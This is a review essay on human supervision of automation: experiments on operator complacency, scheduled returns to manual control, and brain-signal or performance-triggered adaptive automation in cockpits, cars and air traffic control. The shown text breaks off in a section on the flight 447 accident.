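In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the result that made scheduled returns to manual control seem necessary. Non-pilots did tracking and fuel management by hand while the computer monitored the engines. They caught over 75 per cent of malfunctions when they monitored the engines themselves, but only about 32 per cent of those that the automation missed. The drop appeared after about 20 minutes. The main figures also appear in *The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, a collection of Navy research papers edited by Morrison (1993).

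In 1992, Parasuraman and colleagues compared automation of constant reliability with automation whose reliability alternated between 56.25 and 87.5 per cent every ten minutes. The 24 participants worked for two hours. Those with alternating reliability caught more than 80 per cent of failures after the first 40 minutes. Those with constant reliability caught few, and it made no difference whether each block contained two failures or seven. When the automation stopped working altogether for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up with the others. People seem to have stopped checking the automation more because its reliability was constant than because it failed rarely.

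The instructions may have contributed. The researchers told participants to focus on tracking and fuel management because the computer would do the monitoring, but also said that the computer was not completely reliable and that participants had to supervise it. Participants who mostly ignored the gauges were therefore partly following the instructions. A flight crew whose duties include watching the engines might do better than 32 per cent.

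Despite the poor detection rate, people can be safer with the automation than without it if it is reliable enough. At 87.5 per cent reliability, the computer corrects 14 of 16 malfunctions, and a person who catches 32 per cent of the rest brings the total to about 92 per cent, well above the 75 per cent that people managed alone. At 56.25 per cent reliability, the total is only about 70 per cent. But a safety argument that relies on human fallback depends on how many of the machine's own failures the person catches, and 32 per cent is poor at either level of reliability.

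In a comparison in Morrison's collection, eight pilots caught about 70 per cent of malfunctions under manual control and about 55 per cent of failures under automation. Twelve non-pilots scored lower overall but showed the same pattern. With only eight pilots, the comparison gives a poor estimate of how much experience protects people from the decline under automation.

### Ten minutes of manual monitoring

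Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether temporarily returning a task to manual control could restore detection. Participants worked for three 30-minute sessions with the engine monitoring automated. Everyone in one group took over the monitoring for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, before the computer resumed it. Participants in another group did so only if their detection up to that point had fallen short of a set standard. Control groups had static automation throughout.

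All groups detected few failures during the first 40 minutes of automation. After the hand-back to manual control, both groups eligible for it detected significantly more failures than the control groups did.

The researchers' paper in the Morrison collection reports detection rates for this design from a test with 18 non-pilots. Participants caught about 35 per cent of failures in the first 40 minutes. After the hand-back, they spent another 40 minutes under automation, and the two groups that had been eligible for the hand-back averaged about 62 per cent. Another paper in the collection, by Hilburn and colleagues, reports that in the first ten minutes after the hand-back, the eligible groups caught about 60 per cent of failures and the controls about 30 per cent. The gap then narrowed.

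Returning everyone to manual control worked about as well as returning only those who performed below a set standard, but the two groups may have received nearly the same treatment. Hilburn and colleagues set the standard at 57 per cent, and people were averaging about 35 per cent, so most of the performance-based group probably fell short and did the same ten minutes of manual monitoring as everyone in the other group. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether a fixed schedule is as good as one that responds to the individual.

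Experienced pilots also improved after a hand-back, though they started from a higher level. In another test, non-pilots took over the monitoring twice in two hours, and their detection was better after the hand-backs than before. Parasuraman and his colleagues suggested that repeated hand-backs might remove the problem indefinitely, and that designers could choose the interval to suit the detection rate they needed. Two hand-backs in two hours are weak evidence for either suggestion, because people may respond less to the tenth interruption of a long shift than to the second.

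It is also unclear why returning the task to manual control worked. The researchers think that people become less involved in an automated task over time, and that doing it by hand renews their involvement. But a block of manual monitoring normally contains 16 malfunctions, which would remind participants that faults were common and show them what to look for. The change of activity may also have helped, since Mackworth's watchkeepers recovered after a break or a telephone call. The control groups continued under automation, so the comparison cannot separate these explanations. If the benefit came from seeing malfunctions, it might not carry over to real flights, because a pilot who monitors healthy engines for ten minutes will usually see nothing go wrong.

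### A replication without the gain

Stader, Leavens and colleagues (2013), in *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance*, repeated the mid-experiment return to manual control with 60 participants. They also wanted to compare the original task battery with its successor, which has essentially the same tasks and more setup options, according to NASA's user's guide, *The Multi-Attribute Task Battery II (MATB-II) Software*. Four groups used the old or the new version on a cathode-ray screen or a flat panel, and took over the monitoring halfway through. A fifth group used the old version on a cathode-ray screen and had no return to manual control.

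The return to manual control made no significant difference. The researchers could have missed a modest benefit, but their groups were probably about twice as large as those in the 18-person test, so they would more likely than not have found another rise in detection from 35 to 62 per cent.

Monitoring differed significantly between the two versions of the battery. Details of the gauges and displays can therefore change how many failures people catch, even when the tasks are nominally the same. A detection rate from one version may not hold for the other, and is even less likely to hold in a cockpit.

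### Ninety minutes at four levels of reliability

Avril, Cegarra and colleagues published a longer test in 2022, using an open-source version of the battery and an eye-tracker. Eighty students worked for nine ten-minute blocks with the monitoring automated. Half took over the monitoring in the fourth and seventh blocks, and the other half never did. Depending on the group, the automation corrected 0, 56.25, 87.5 or 100 per cent of the malfunctions, with ten students in each combination of correction rate and schedule.

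*Automatisation de l'information et fiabilité* (Avril, 2020), the thesis that contains the study, reports the detection rates. It gives none for perfectly reliable automation because there were no failures to detect.

| Reliability of the automation | Static, first block | Static, last block | With hand-backs, first block | With hand-backs, last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | 94% | 73% | 94% |
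| 56.25% | 68% | 73% | 78% | 94% |
| 87.5% | 65% | 75% | 60% | 65% |

The students under static automation caught about 70 per cent of failures at the start and slightly more at the end, whereas the non-pilots of the 1990s had caught about a third. There was therefore much less of a problem for a return to manual control to correct.

At 56.25 per cent reliability, the students with hand-backs finished 21 percentage points ahead of those without, but they were already ten points ahead in the first block, before anyone had taken over. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that the final gap was not statistically significant. At 87.5 per cent reliability, the students with hand-backs finished ten points behind. Each of them had only two failures to catch in a block, so a few lucky or unlucky glances could move the group's score by that much. These figures provide little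 evidence that the hand-backs improved detection.

The hand-backs did change where students looked, at least for a while. With perfectly reliable automation and no hand-backs, students looked at the engine gauges for 77 seconds in the first block and only 22 in the last. The next table shows the results for equally reliable automation with hand-backs.

| Block | Seconds spent looking at the gauges |
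|---|---|
| 1 | 76 |
| 3 | 49 |
| 4 (manual) | 112 |
| 5 | 58 |
| 6 | 40 |
| 7 (manual) | 114 |
| 8 | 56 |
| 9 | 36 |

Each hand-back more than doubled the time students spent looking at the gauges, but most of the increase disappeared in the next ten minutes. By the second block after the first hand-back, they were looking at the gauges less than they had just before it. The effect lasted longer when the automation was unreliable. At 56.25 per cent reliability, students spent as much time looking at the gauges after the first hand-back as they had during it.

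This pattern is awkward for anyone who wants to use hand-backs with highly reliable equipment, where people have the strongest reason to look away. Students with perfect automation never faced a failure, so the experiment could not show whether looking for 36 seconds in ten minutes would have been enough to catch one. They probably could not have judged how much looking was needed, since students gave the automation a trust rating of about 6.5 out of 10 whether it corrected 87.5 per cent of malfunctions or all of them.

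The students' confidence in their own ability was also unreliable. With perfect automation, their average confidence that they could do the monitoring themselves rose from 4.2 out of 10 after half an hour to about 6 after an hour, even though half of them had not done it by hand since their training. Avril suggests that they came to regard the machine's performance as their own. An operator in this position might decline a practice session because they think it's unnecessary.

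### Professional pilots and gradual failures

In 2001 Galster and Parasuraman reported a test of remedies for complacency in instrument-rated general-aviation pilots. The test came out of a research project in which such pilots flew a light-aircraft simulator and benefited when the automation adjusted to their workload. That finding supports adaptive automation, but it supports handing tasks back at fixed times only indirectly, if at all.

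A more recent experiment bears on the assumption behind all hand-backs that people notice problems sooner when they are in control. Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025), in *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, had 20 professional pilots fly a simulated twin-propeller aircraft, sometimes by hand and sometimes on autopilot. In some flights one engine gradually lost power, and in others ice built up and made the aircraft pitch slowly upwards, with no alarm for either problem.

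Pilots took about 20 seconds to notice the failing engine, whether they were flying by hand or on autopilot. They noticed the ice after 70 seconds on average when flying by hand and 78 on autopilot, a difference that just missed statistical significance. But eight pilots on autopilot noticed the ice only when the aircraft began to stall, compared with two flying by hand.

Those two seem to have been correcting the upward pitch without realising it. Manual control can hide a slow failure from the person compensating for it. The autopilot also compensates, but it frees the pilot to watch the engine instruments, and 13 of the 20 pilots on autopilot discovered the engine failure from the pressure gauge. Keeping a hand on the control column as the autopilot moved it helped pilots notice the ice, which no instrument showed directly. Pilots on autopilot who did so noticed the ice 23 seconds earlier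 on average than those who did not.

Earlier experiments that van den Eijkel and colleagues cite had mixed results too. People controlling a simple tracking task were quicker than people who only watched to notice a change in how it responded. But in simulators of large jets, those who watched were quicker to notice departures from the flight path, possibly because the others were too busy flying. Returning a task to manual control could therefore improve the operator's attention to that task and reduce attention to everything else.

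Pilots who noticed a problem also did not always diagnose it correctly. All the pilots identified the engine failure, but many mistook the ice for a jammed control surface, runaway trim or shifted cargo. Only six named ice as the plausible cause.

### Drivers who took the wheel every six minutes

Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, tested returning control to drivers in a simulator at the University of Leeds. The automated car steered and controlled its speed and distance from the car ahead on a motorway. On one drive, the automation switched off every six minutes and came back on a minute later. On another, it switched off whenever the driver looked away from the road for ten seconds or more. The researchers analysed data from 37 experienced drivers, who had all used the simulator's automation before.

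Drivers made few steering corrections for about ten seconds after the automation switched off, then many, and the car moved about in its lane. They needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily, however the handover had come about. At their average speed, the car covered more than a kilometre in that time.

Drivers kept their eyes more steadily on the road after the fixed-interval handovers. They also made more small steering corrections, which Merat and colleagues interpret as better control, although such corrections also tend to increase when driving becomes more demanding. How much the car wandered within its lane did not differ significantly. The comparison is biased towards the fixed schedule, because the other system returned control only to drivers who had just been looking elsewhere.

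The system that reacted to drivers' eyes had one useful effect. By the third handover, about half the drivers had learned to keep the automation on by facing the road. This shows that they could look where required, but not that they were thinking about what they saw.

Every drive, including a comparison drive in which the automation stayed on nearly all the way, ended with an obstruction that forced drivers to take over and change lanes. The researchers based their statistical comparison on the first handover of each drive, and measured how well people resumed driving when the automation switched off. They did not report whether earlier practice helped at the obstruction, which would have been a good test of whether regular hand-backs prepare people for a necessary takeover. They also considered regular switching "not a particularly practical method" of keeping drivers involved.

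In *Effects of scheduled manual driving on drowsiness*, Wu, Kihara and colleagues (2019) put 115 people aged 20 to 70 in a simulated automated car for 31 minutes. Some drove by hand for ten minutes partway through, then had ten more minutes of automation. At the end, everyone received a request to take over to avoid a collision.

Earlier research had suggested that scheduled manual driving keeps people awake. In this experiment, any reduction in drowsiness was no longer significant at the takeover ten minutes later. The manual period made no significant difference to how younger drivers responded, but older drivers who had driven by hand steered and braked significantly later than those who had not. Wu and colleagues advise against unnecessary switching between automated and manual driving for older people.

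The experiment tested whether a hand-back improves the response to a single emergency, which the engine-gauge experiments did not test. The hand-back did not improve the response, and for some people it made the response worse. Because the car alerted drivers to the danger, the experiment did not test whether a spell of manual driving helps people notice a failure that comes without a warning.

### The costs of switching

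In an early study, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues, 1991), 24 non-pilots did the three tasks of the battery by hand for ten minutes, then with one task automated for ten minutes, then by hand again, and repeated the cycle four times. They did no worse after returning to manual control than before the automation, which suggested that switching did not impair performance. Across all the measures they did slightly better, by an average of 3.75 per cent according to Morrison's collection.

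However, the researchers averaged performance over ten-minute blocks. The drivers in Leeds were unsteady for about 40 seconds, which is less than 7 per cent of such a block. A lapse that short could be hidden by the average but still cause an accident. The 1991 experiment shows that people recover fully within a few minutes, but it provides little evidence about the moments just after a handover.

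More frequent switching may do lasting harm to performance. In a study that Hilburn and colleagues describe in the Morrison collection, each switch automated the tracking task for two minutes. In some sessions participants decided when to switch, and in others the computer switched at the times another participant had chosen. Participants had between three and ten switches in 20 minutes. According to a preliminary analysis, those with more switches did worse on all three performance measures, though this difference was smaller when they controlled the timing themselves. But the researchers did not assign the number of switches at random, and people who were struggling may have turned on the automation more often.

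These drawbacks limit how a hand-back schedule could work. The Leeds drivers had one minute of manual control at a time and spent more than half of it settling down. Longer periods would allow more steady control but lose more of the benefit of automation. An operator of a fast-moving system should probably get advance warning and take over when little is happening, as airlines already advise for hand-flying. But an operator who always takes over at a calm, announced moment gets no practice at taking over unexpectedly.

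### Rare failures and lasting skill

In the engine-gauge experiments, imperfect automation typically missed two or seven failures every ten minutes, which people had to find themselves. When it did not work at all, they had to find all 16. An airline pilot may wait years for one serious failure. Researchers have also tested people with a single failure in a 30-minute session. Those who had to do tracking and fuel management at the same time were worse at catching it than at catching malfunctions when they monitored manually, and more of them caught it when it occurred in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. The loss of vigilance therefore does not depend on having many failures. It is still unknown whether a hand-back would help people catch a single, unannounced failure, because none of the hand-back experiments tested this.

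Scheduled returns to manual control might be less effective when failures are rare. If they worked in the 1990s experiments by reminding people that malfunctions were common, ten uneventful minutes of manual control could even reassure an operator that the system needs little watching. Comparisons of constant and alternating reliability suggest that unpredictability keeps people alert, but, as Bainbridge warned, operators would lose trust in real equipment that was made to fail on purpose.

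The sessions were also short. The participants who spent longest under automation worked for about two hours, and most were students or others with no professional experience of the task. A control-room operator on a 12-hour night shift is likely to be more tired, but knows the plant well and may have developed habits for staying alert. These differences could make the effect of a hand-back larger or smaller.

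Even if monitoring reliably improved, most of the skills needed to take over from automation would remain untested. Participants who saw a pointer out of place only had to press the matching key. They did not have to work out which of several instruments was false, choose a procedure or bring an unstable aircraft under control. The researchers also measured attention only over the next 40 minutes, whereas skills decay over months.

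To maintain skill as well, scheduled returns to manual control would have to give operators years of regular practice at the tasks automation has taken over. An airline pilot, for example, might regularly fly an arrival on raw data or navigate without the flight management computer. Watching engine gauges for ten minutes on every flight would not have helped the pilots in the 747 simulator who could no longer navigate by radio beacons.

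## Automation that shifts tasks according to workload or operator state

Adaptive automation takes over a task when the operator seems overloaded and gives one back when the operator seems to have too little to do. A fixed schedule, by contrast, returns a task at the set time even if the operator is already busy. In most experiments, adaptive automation made the work feel easier, but researchers have rarely tested whether it also leaves operators able to take over when the automation fails.

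### The control loop

An adaptive system repeats four steps:

1. It measures something about the operator or the situation, such as how many signals the operator misses.
2. It compares the measurement with a threshold.
3. If the measurement has crossed the threshold, it moves a task from the person to the machine or back.
4. It measures again, and keeps or reverses the change.

In *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages*, Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues (2002) tested a simple loop of this kind. Students used a simulated radar screen to clear aircraft to land while watching a gauge whose pointer sometimes strayed into a red zone. Their score on the gauge task was used to measure spare capacity, because people who are busy with aircraft miss more of these movements. When a student's score fell one standard deviation below their training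 average, the computer began to help with the aircraft. It stopped when the score rose to one standard deviation above that average.

For a student who caught 70 per cent of deviations in training, with a standard deviation of 10 points, help would start below 60 per cent and end at 80. Between those scores, help would stay on or off as it was. With a single threshold, the system could switch help on and off each time the score crossed it.

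Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) classify adaptive systems by what triggers a change and by how the system then changes its behaviour. A designer can choose the trigger and the response separately. A system that detects overload might take a task away from the operator, or leave the task and remove clutter from the display.

### What can trigger a change

*Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) reviews four kinds of trigger for shifting tasks between the operator and the automation, which designers can combine.

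| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Critical event | An attack begins and the aircraft activates its defences | Ignores how the operator is actually coping |
| Performance, as a sign of workload | The operator misses too many signals | May react to small, passing fluctuations |
| Model of the operator | Software predicts that the coming tasks will be too much for one person | Only as good as the theory behind the model |
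| Bodily signals | Brain activity or heart rate changes | Readings are hard to interpret and to record cleanly in a cockpit |

Critical events are the simplest trigger, because the system needs no information about the operator. In one mode of Aegis, the US Navy's ship defence system, the system prepares a missile when an enemy aircraft is within a set range, but a person still presses the fire button. Designers have to foresee the event, so this trigger is of limited use in the unforeseen failures that worried Bainbridge.

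Models have a similar limit. *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations* (Montgomery, 2001) notes that operators can more easily predict switches planned in advance, but that these switches may be less useful when events are unpredictable, as in an emergency.

Bodily signals appeal to researchers who study monitoring because electrodes can record them continuously. Performance measures may provide little data, since someone supervising a machine may press hardly any buttons for an hour.

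Performance scores are also ambiguous, because a person may miss signals due to overload or inattention, which need opposite responses. In the 1996 hand-back experiment, the researchers treated poor monitoring as a sign of inattention and gave participants more to do. In a 2009 experiment with unmanned vehicles, a team that included one of the same researchers treated missed changes on a map as a sign of overload and gave participants less to do. A system that used only the score could make either problem worse.

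### NASA's brain-signal system

The best-known bodily trigger is an engagement index that Pope, Bogart and Bartolome published in 1995. Electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity, and software measures the power in three frequency bands. Beta activity (13 to 22 cycles a second) tends to increase when people are alert. Alpha (8 to 13) and theta (4 to 8) tend to increase as they become less attentive. The index compares them:

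engagement index = 20 × beta power ÷ (alpha power + theta power)

If beta makes up 20 per cent of the total power and alpha and theta together make up 60 per cent, the index is 6.7. If beta rises to 30 per cent and alpha and theta together fall to 50 per cent, the index rises to 12. Multiplying by 20 only changes the scale.

In the experiments, participants did a joystick tracking task as part of NASA's task battery. The computer took over the tracking when the index rose above the person's own baseline, and the person had to track by hand again when the index fell below it.

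This is negative feedback, as in a thermostat. Tracking by hand should raise engagement, so the system assigns it to people when their engagement is low and automates it when their engagement is high. Each change pushes the index back towards the baseline. Under positive feedback, the system would do the reverse, automating the task when people were already disengaged and pushing the index further from the baseline.

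Freeman and colleagues found in 1999 and 2000 that people tracked better under negative feedback than under positive feedback. This suggests that the index measures something relevant to performance, but the comparison is a weak test of whether adaptive automation helps, because positive feedback may have made tracking worse than it would be under ordinary automation. Prinzel and colleagues reported in 2000 that tracking was about 15 per cent better with the adaptive system than when people tracked by hand throughout, but tracking by hand gave people no breaks, so any automation might have helped.

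A stricter test gives the control group the same switching schedule. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues did this in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* with 40 students, 36 of whom they could include in the analysis. For half the students, their own brain signals triggered the switches in the tracking task. Each of the others received a copy of one of those students' schedules, so the switches did not depend on their own engagement. All the students also had to catch failures of an automated gauge monitor.

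Students whose own signals controlled the switching caught 87 per cent of the failures, and those with copied schedules caught 77 per cent. The first group rated their workload at 58.6 out of 100, and the second at 63.3. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the first group was no better at tracking. With so few students and such varied scores, the experiment could have missed a useful benefit, but it provides little evidence that timing the switches by brain signals works better than switching at arbitrary moments.

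One result did favour the brain-signal system. When the screen went blank at the end of each trial, students had to recall the readings on five displays. Among students with copied schedules, those whose questionnaire answers suggested complacency about automation remembered less than the others. Among students whose own signals controlled the switching, the complacent ones remembered about as much as the rest. The finding comes from a subgroup of a small sample, and recalling a display is only part of knowing what has gone wrong.

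### Delay, misreading and rapid switching

Brain signals fluctuate from moment to moment, so the software has to average them. Bailey and colleagues averaged over the previous 20 seconds and updated the index every two seconds. Ten seconds after a sudden loss of engagement, half the data in the average would still come from before the loss. The original system averaged over 40 seconds, according to *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon* (Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues, 2019). A shorter average reacts sooner but also responds to more meaningless fluctuations.

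The system that Kaber and colleagues tested shifted work between the operator and the automation only at the end of a full minute. That may be fast enough when traffic builds up gradually, but it would have been too slow for the emergency on flight 447, which became critical within about a minute. At best, such a system might have kept the crew more alert beforehand.

The system can also misread the operator. Blinks add power to the theta band, and talking and moving also disturb the recording. If overload is rare, even an accurate detector will often be wrong when it reports overload. Suppose an operator is overloaded at 50 of 1,000 checks, and the system detects 90 per cent of those cases but wrongly reports overload at 10 per cent of the other checks. It would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about two-thirds of its interventions would take work from someone who was coping.

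Adaptive automation can detect overload correctly and still fail to relieve it. One group in the air traffic experiment received a table of every aircraft's speed, direction and collision risk. The table seems to have held the students' attention, and they did worse on the gauge with the table than without it. Their low gauge scores then kept the table switched on, because the system returned to manual control only when the score rose. The system was designed on the assumption that automation would reduce workload, and it had no way to detect that the automation was adding to it.

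Operators can also lose track of which tasks are theirs when control switches rapidly. In the brain-signal experiment, the computer kept the tracking task for an average of only 10 seconds at a time. The Leeds drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily after the automation switched off, so a driver might never regain steady steering if control switched this quickly.

Montgomery measured this kind of confusion by counting how often people responded to a task that the computer was already doing. In the first experiment, with 17 students, these errors were proportionally more common when the machine started the automation, particularly when it also determined when to return the task. In a second experiment, the machine signalled that a change was due and the operator made it, which reduced the errors. They also seemed to decrease when the system waited for a sustained change in performance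 before switching. Waiting makes the system steadier but slower to respond, and performance on the secondary tasks fell slightly.

### Air traffic control and unmanned vehicles

Kaber and colleagues wanted to know which parts of a job suit adaptive automation. They tested 40 students in five groups of eight, in two 20-minute trials each. In four of the groups, the computer sometimes helped with one part of the work:

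- searching the screen for aircraft
- showing the table of aircraft and possible collisions
- ranking the aircraft by urgency
- completing a landing clearance after one click instead of two

In the second trial, students whose computer sometimes completed clearances did better during their manual minutes than the fifth group, which worked by hand throughout. Intermittent automation therefore did not seem to harm their manual work, at least over 40 minutes, and may have improved it. Students did not rate their overall workload significantly lower with adaptive automation than with manual work.

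The experiment had no group with static automation, so it cannot show that adapting the help was better than giving it all the time. Comparisons between the kinds of help are also uncertain. Students with automated searching or clearances handled five aircraft at a time, while those with the table or the ranking handled six. The researchers chose these numbers to make the workloads similar, but based them on pilot tests with only a few people.

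Kaber and colleagues describe an earlier study that did include constant automation. In 1997 Hilburn and colleagues gave experienced air traffic controllers a computer aid that planned descents and suggested ways to avoid conflicts. Mental workload rose less when the aid came on only in heavy traffic than when it was always on or always off. This is good evidence that adaptive automation can reduce the workload of trained staff, but it doesn't show much about how they would cope if the aid failed.

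*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) reported a large advantage for adaptive over static automation. Sixteen young adults supervised an unmanned aircraft and an unmanned ground vehicle on simulated five-minute reconnaissance missions. They identified targets, rerouted the ground vehicle around obstacles and answered radio calls. They also had to notice when an icon on the map moved, a measure of their awareness.

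Each participant worked under three conditions. One had no automation. In the static condition, software began identifying the targets halfway through the mission. In the adaptive condition, the software started at the same point, but only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the first four icon movements.

| Second half of the mission | No automation | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
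| Icon movements noticed | 23% | 43% | 58% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 30% | 58% | 66% |
| Workload rating for the mission (0–100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The difference between static and adaptive automation was significant for icon movements and workload, but not for the questions. The rise from 42.9 to 57.8 per cent of icon movements is a relative improvement of about 35 per cent, but Parasuraman and colleagues give it as 54 per cent in one place and 34 per cent in another.

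Adaptation seems unlikely to have caused this improvement, because the adaptive and static conditions provided the same help at the same time in 60 of 64 missions (16 participants each flew four adaptive missions). When the radio task was difficult, every participant fell below the threshold, so the software came on at the same moment as in the static condition. When the radio task was easy, the software stayed off for three participants in the first round and one in the second. The difference may be due to chance or to what participants expected of the system.

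The computer also checked performance only once during the experiment, and any help it gave stayed on until the end. Nobody had to take the target task back, with or without warning, so the results don't show how well people can take over.

### Tests with trained controllers

Researchers have since tested brain-signal triggers in realistic air traffic simulators. Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, recruited 12 student controllers who were finishing three years of training in Toulouse. Each completed one 15-minute scenario with the adaptive system enabled and one with it disabled. When enabled, the system activated mostly in heavy traffic, as intended, and reduced the controllers' mental workload.

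When the index of controllers' workload was high, the display hid aircraft irrelevant to the controller's sector, suppressed less critical alerts and highlighted the aircraft calling on the radio. It took over none of the controllers' tasks, so they kept practising making decisions under heavy traffic. If the system had failed, they would have had to manage a cluttered screen again, which the experiment did not test.

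Di Flumeri and colleagues addressed the opposite problem, controllers with too little to do. They tested 14 professional controllers (average age 45) from Italy's air navigation service on a simulator of the highly automated control rooms expected in coming decades. The controllers mostly watched, and intervened only in rare conflicts and emergencies. When brain signals and eye movements indicated falling vigilance, the system reduced automation so that the controllers had to do some tasks by hand, such as accepting incoming aircraft.

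In a comparison scenario, automation stayed at its highest level. Vigilance declined during long periods of high automation, and the adaptive system kept the controllers more involved. Brain signals, eye movements, performance and the controllers' own ratings all supported this result. Brain signals alone would have been weak evidence, because the system was using them to decide when to intervene.

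Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the problem of keeping a professional ready to take over. But the controllers may have benefited simply from having more to do. The student experiment with copied schedules is a reason to take this possibility seriously. Testing whether the sensors were necessary would have required a group that received the same work at fixed or copied times.

### What the 2025 meta-analysis measured

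In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) pooled 35 experiments published since 2000 that compared adaptive or adaptable automation with static automation or manual work. The table gives her results as standardised differences.

| Outcome | Average benefit | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lower workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |

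None of the 35 studies measured whether people retained their skills over the long term. Only two had participants do the task by hand after working with adaptive automation. In one, their manual performance did not differ significantly from that of people who had used static automation. The other suggested a slight decline.

Johnson combines recovery from failure with detection of critical events and tests of how well people understood the situation, and does not report the number of studies or the result for each measure. The 0.30 is therefore not an estimate of how much adaptive automation improves takeovers, because an operator can answer questions about a display correctly and still be unable to control the system behind it. She also pools comparisons with static automation and with manual work, although only the comparisons with static automation show whether adapting the automation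 helps.

The figures look approximate. All three confidence intervals have the same width, which would be surprising if different numbers of studies had measured each outcome, and the paper doesn't identify the 35 studies it includes. Johnson reports that triggers based on the operator's state gave the largest benefits and performance triggers the smallest, but provides no figures for that comparison.

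Johnson's conclusion that well-designed adaptive automation improves performance "while reducing workload and safeguarding skills" therefore goes further than her results on skills. In 1992, Parasuraman and colleagues listed skill maintenance as a proposed benefit and stressed how little evidence there was for adaptive automation in general. By 2016, Aricò and colleagues also described the benefit as demonstrated. Johnson calls for long-term studies of skill retention, which could show whether adaptive automation does maintain skills.

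### Should the operator decide?

Under adaptable automation, the operator decides when tasks shift between human and machine. Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues reviewed 14 studies in *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction* (2023) and found support for both adaptive and adaptable automation. They report that in a 2013 study by Sauer and colleagues, operators who controlled the automation themselves had a lower workload, understood the situation better and trusted the system more. They also cite Calhoun, who argued in 2022 that direct comparisons favour adaptable automation on performance and perceived workload.

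Supporters of adaptive automation reply that deciding when to ask for help is itself a task. In a second experiment, Bailey and colleagues let students press a key to have the computer do the tracking for ten seconds. These students rated their workload at 73.5, against 60.5 for students who got help on the same schedule without having to choose it, and they managed a fuel system less accurately. Their workload was also higher than that of the brain-signal group in the first experiment, though the two groups' performance did not differ significantly. A busy operator may also fail to notice the need for help until it is too late.

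Ten seconds is a short time, however, and a student who wanted a minute's relief had to ask for it six times. Bailey and colleagues accept that longer periods might have worked better. The disagreement over workload may therefore depend largely on how much effort each system requires to switch. A pilot who turns on an autopilot for an hour makes only one decision, which takes little effort.

Operators' reluctance to use automation could help them keep up their manual skills. Most of the students with the key automated the tracking for only about 7 per cent of the time. Saghafian and colleagues say that adaptable automation helps people retain manual skills, which is plausible if they choose to do more by hand. But operators who trust a reliable machine may leave more of the work to it, as airline pilots often do. Avril's students also became more confident in their own monitoring while a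 perfect machine was doing it for them.

The system can also share the decision with the operator by proposing a change and leaving the operator to make it, as in Montgomery's second experiment. The designers of the Pilot's Associate, a US military project to build an automated assistant for fighter pilots, planned to let the system act without consent only when a failure to act would have immediate and dire consequences. Asking for consent keeps the operator informed in ordinary conditions, but it gives an already overloaded pilot one more question to answer.

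None of this shows which approach better prepares people for a takeover. Saghafian and colleagues note that most automation research takes place in normal conditions rather than during system breakdowns. The system operators prefer in normal conditions may not be the one they cope with best when it fails.

### Relief at busy moments and the loss of practice

A system that automates a task only when workload is high gives operators no practice in the conditions where taking over is hardest. They do the task by hand in light traffic or calm weather, and the computer does it at busy times. If the computer fails during a busy period, operators have to resume a task they have recently practised only when it was easy.

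In the air traffic experiment, the computer helped for 26 per cent of the time on average, and the students worked by hand for the rest. The rule tended to switch the help on after the minutes in which they had coped worst, so they missed much of the practice at recovering from overload. A record of total manual hours would not show this gap.

Performance triggers also tend to help weaker operators most. In the unmanned-vehicle experiment, the software took over target identification only for people who noticed fewer than half of the icon movements. This makes sense for a single mission, but over years of daily use, the people with the weakest skills would get the least practice, and their scores would keep triggering more help.

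Operators might also come to expect help from the automation. Johnson warns that people may fail to take over because they think the automation will deal with the situation. Adaptive automation could encourage this more than static automation does, because it repeatedly helps when things get difficult.

Removing the help is not an obvious solution, because an overloaded controller may immediately make a dangerous mistake, whereas the loss of skill is gradual and uncertain. Raising the threshold for help would give operators more demanding work but also expose them to more overload. Simplifying the display, as in the Toulouse experiment, might relieve them without taking the task away, but none of these studies tested whether that preserves skill.

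A simulator offers a safer way to separate the two aims. The adaptive system could protect operators at work, while instructors in the simulator regularly gave them a heavy workload, switched off its help without warning and added a fault to diagnose. An employer who introduced adaptive automation would then need to provide more manual practice than before, to replace the difficult moments the system had removed from daily work.

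## Accident reports and before-and-after records from real work

Accident investigations and workplace records include conditions that simulators lack, such as genuine surprise, long quiet shifts and real consequences. But nobody controls how much practice the people in them have had. Investigators of two well-known crashes found that the pilots had too little training for the situation they faced, which is different from losing a skill they once had. The most direct sign of skill loss comes from medicine. After doctors in Poland began using AI assistance, they found fewer precancerous growths when working without it than they had before, although later studies in Norway and Japan found no decline.

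### Flight 447 after the autopilot disconnected

The crew of flight 447 noticed immediately that the autopilot had disconnected, but failed to diagnose the problem or control the aircraft manually. According to the BEA, the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed as it rose. The monitoring copilot saw the climb and told his colleague to descend, but gave him no altitude or nose attitude to aim for. He then went back to looking for the fault.

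The approaching stall was a second problem to notice, and the crew appear to have missed it. The main stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and sounded continuously for 54 seconds, yet neither pilot mentioned it. An altitude alert had been sounding for most of the previous 46 seconds and may have drowned it out. The pilot at the controls may also have thought the aircraft was flying too fast. His flight director kept disappearing and reappearing, and at times displayed nose-up commands. The procedure for unreliable airspeed includes switching the flight director off, but the crew had not started it.

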